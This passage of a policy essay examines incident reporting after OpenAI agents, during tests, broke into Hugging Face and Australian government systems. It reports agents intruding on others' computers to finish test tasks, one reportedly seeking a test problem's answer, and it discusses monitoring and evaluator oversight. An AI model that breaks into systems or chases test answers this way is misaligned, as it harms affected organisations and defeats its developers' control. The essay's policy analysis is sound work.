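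The July breach of Hugging Face raised a similar problem for the EU. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the breach involved two OpenAI models. The National (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI's cyber abilities, as saying that the model was trying to find the answer to a test problem. In both cases, an agent broke into someone else's computers to complete a task its developer had set.

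Hugging Face itself detected the breach of its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the company's August technical report. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, also criticised the EU, calling Europe's response "silent" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

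Benifei's complaint about how the EU found out is stronger than the one about how long it took. OpenAI's statement was public by 23 July, within five days of its discovery, so a company could have followed the code exactly and still published before reporting to the AI Office. A private report might still have contained technical details that a blog post left out. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking the reporting duty. Whether the duty applied depends partly on whether either of the two models was already on the EU market.

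The EU supervises OpenAI's models and wanted to know whether the company could control them. Australia owned one of the computers that an agent had entered, and needed to know about the entry so that it could close the security gap. The AI Act's reporting rules could meet the EU's need, but they impose no general duty on a model provider to tell the victim.

### Telling the country affected

OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, even before it understands what happened. Shortly before the hearing, it reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. It has also said it would support a compulsory system.

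Kwon said the earlier delay happened because the company wanted to establish more of the facts first. That is a reasonable objection to very short deadlines, because a mistaken warning could make an agency shut down a service unnecessarily. But OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to send its email, and the email was still wrong about the credentials. An early report that the company later corrected would have been more useful.

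A reporting deadline would also have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had written to Australia within 48 hours of 12 August, the government would have learned of the breach after 56 days instead of 83. Most of the remaining time passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments, where models now use stored copies of web pages.

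OpenAI is reviewing old tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. If every developer also had to report near misses, a small government might struggle to pick out the urgent reports.

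Notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email reached the right agency but sat in an inbox for about 36 hours, and the agency took another four days to tell the Signals Directorate. A single national contact point would help if it were monitored at weekends. It would also need to protect details of unfixed weaknesses. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. That might give the agency time to fix them, but it could also delay public scrutiny.

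### Rules for models before release

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. The review recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report cyber incidents involving agents, and misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. It also suggested legal protection for companies that report promptly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

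The government is also considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Unlike most EU duties, this one could apply before a company puts anything on the market. The proposed regulator could fine companies that break the rules, and the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia would have separate bodies for testing and enforcement, but a developer that refused a test could face a penalty.

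The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, but Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws. The laws would also be hard to enforce, since the tests may take place on computers in another country. Australia has some influence over OpenAI, which sells products there and is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. It would have much less influence over a developer with no business in the country.

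Another proposal is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see experiments that outside institutes never hear about. They could question a decision to give an unrestricted agent live internet access, and might insist that the company warn Australia when it wanted to wait. But a few evaluators can't read billions of test runs, and OpenAI's own staff took weeks to find this one. The evaluators would also need permission to tell a foreign government what they saw, which their confidentiality agreements might forbid. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where Australia will find people qualified to test models and investigate incidents.

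OpenAI has offered to set up an Australian task force with independent experts to recommend improvements. The task force could help agencies and developers agree on whom to call in an emergency. But it would be a weak check on OpenAI if the company chose its members or decided what they could see.

The most severe proposal is a new criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The offence would cover cases like OpenAI's, where nobody meant the agent to break in. But it could make companies less willing to search their old test records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. The protection for companies that report promptly would reduce that risk, but if it were too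 generous, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting quickly.
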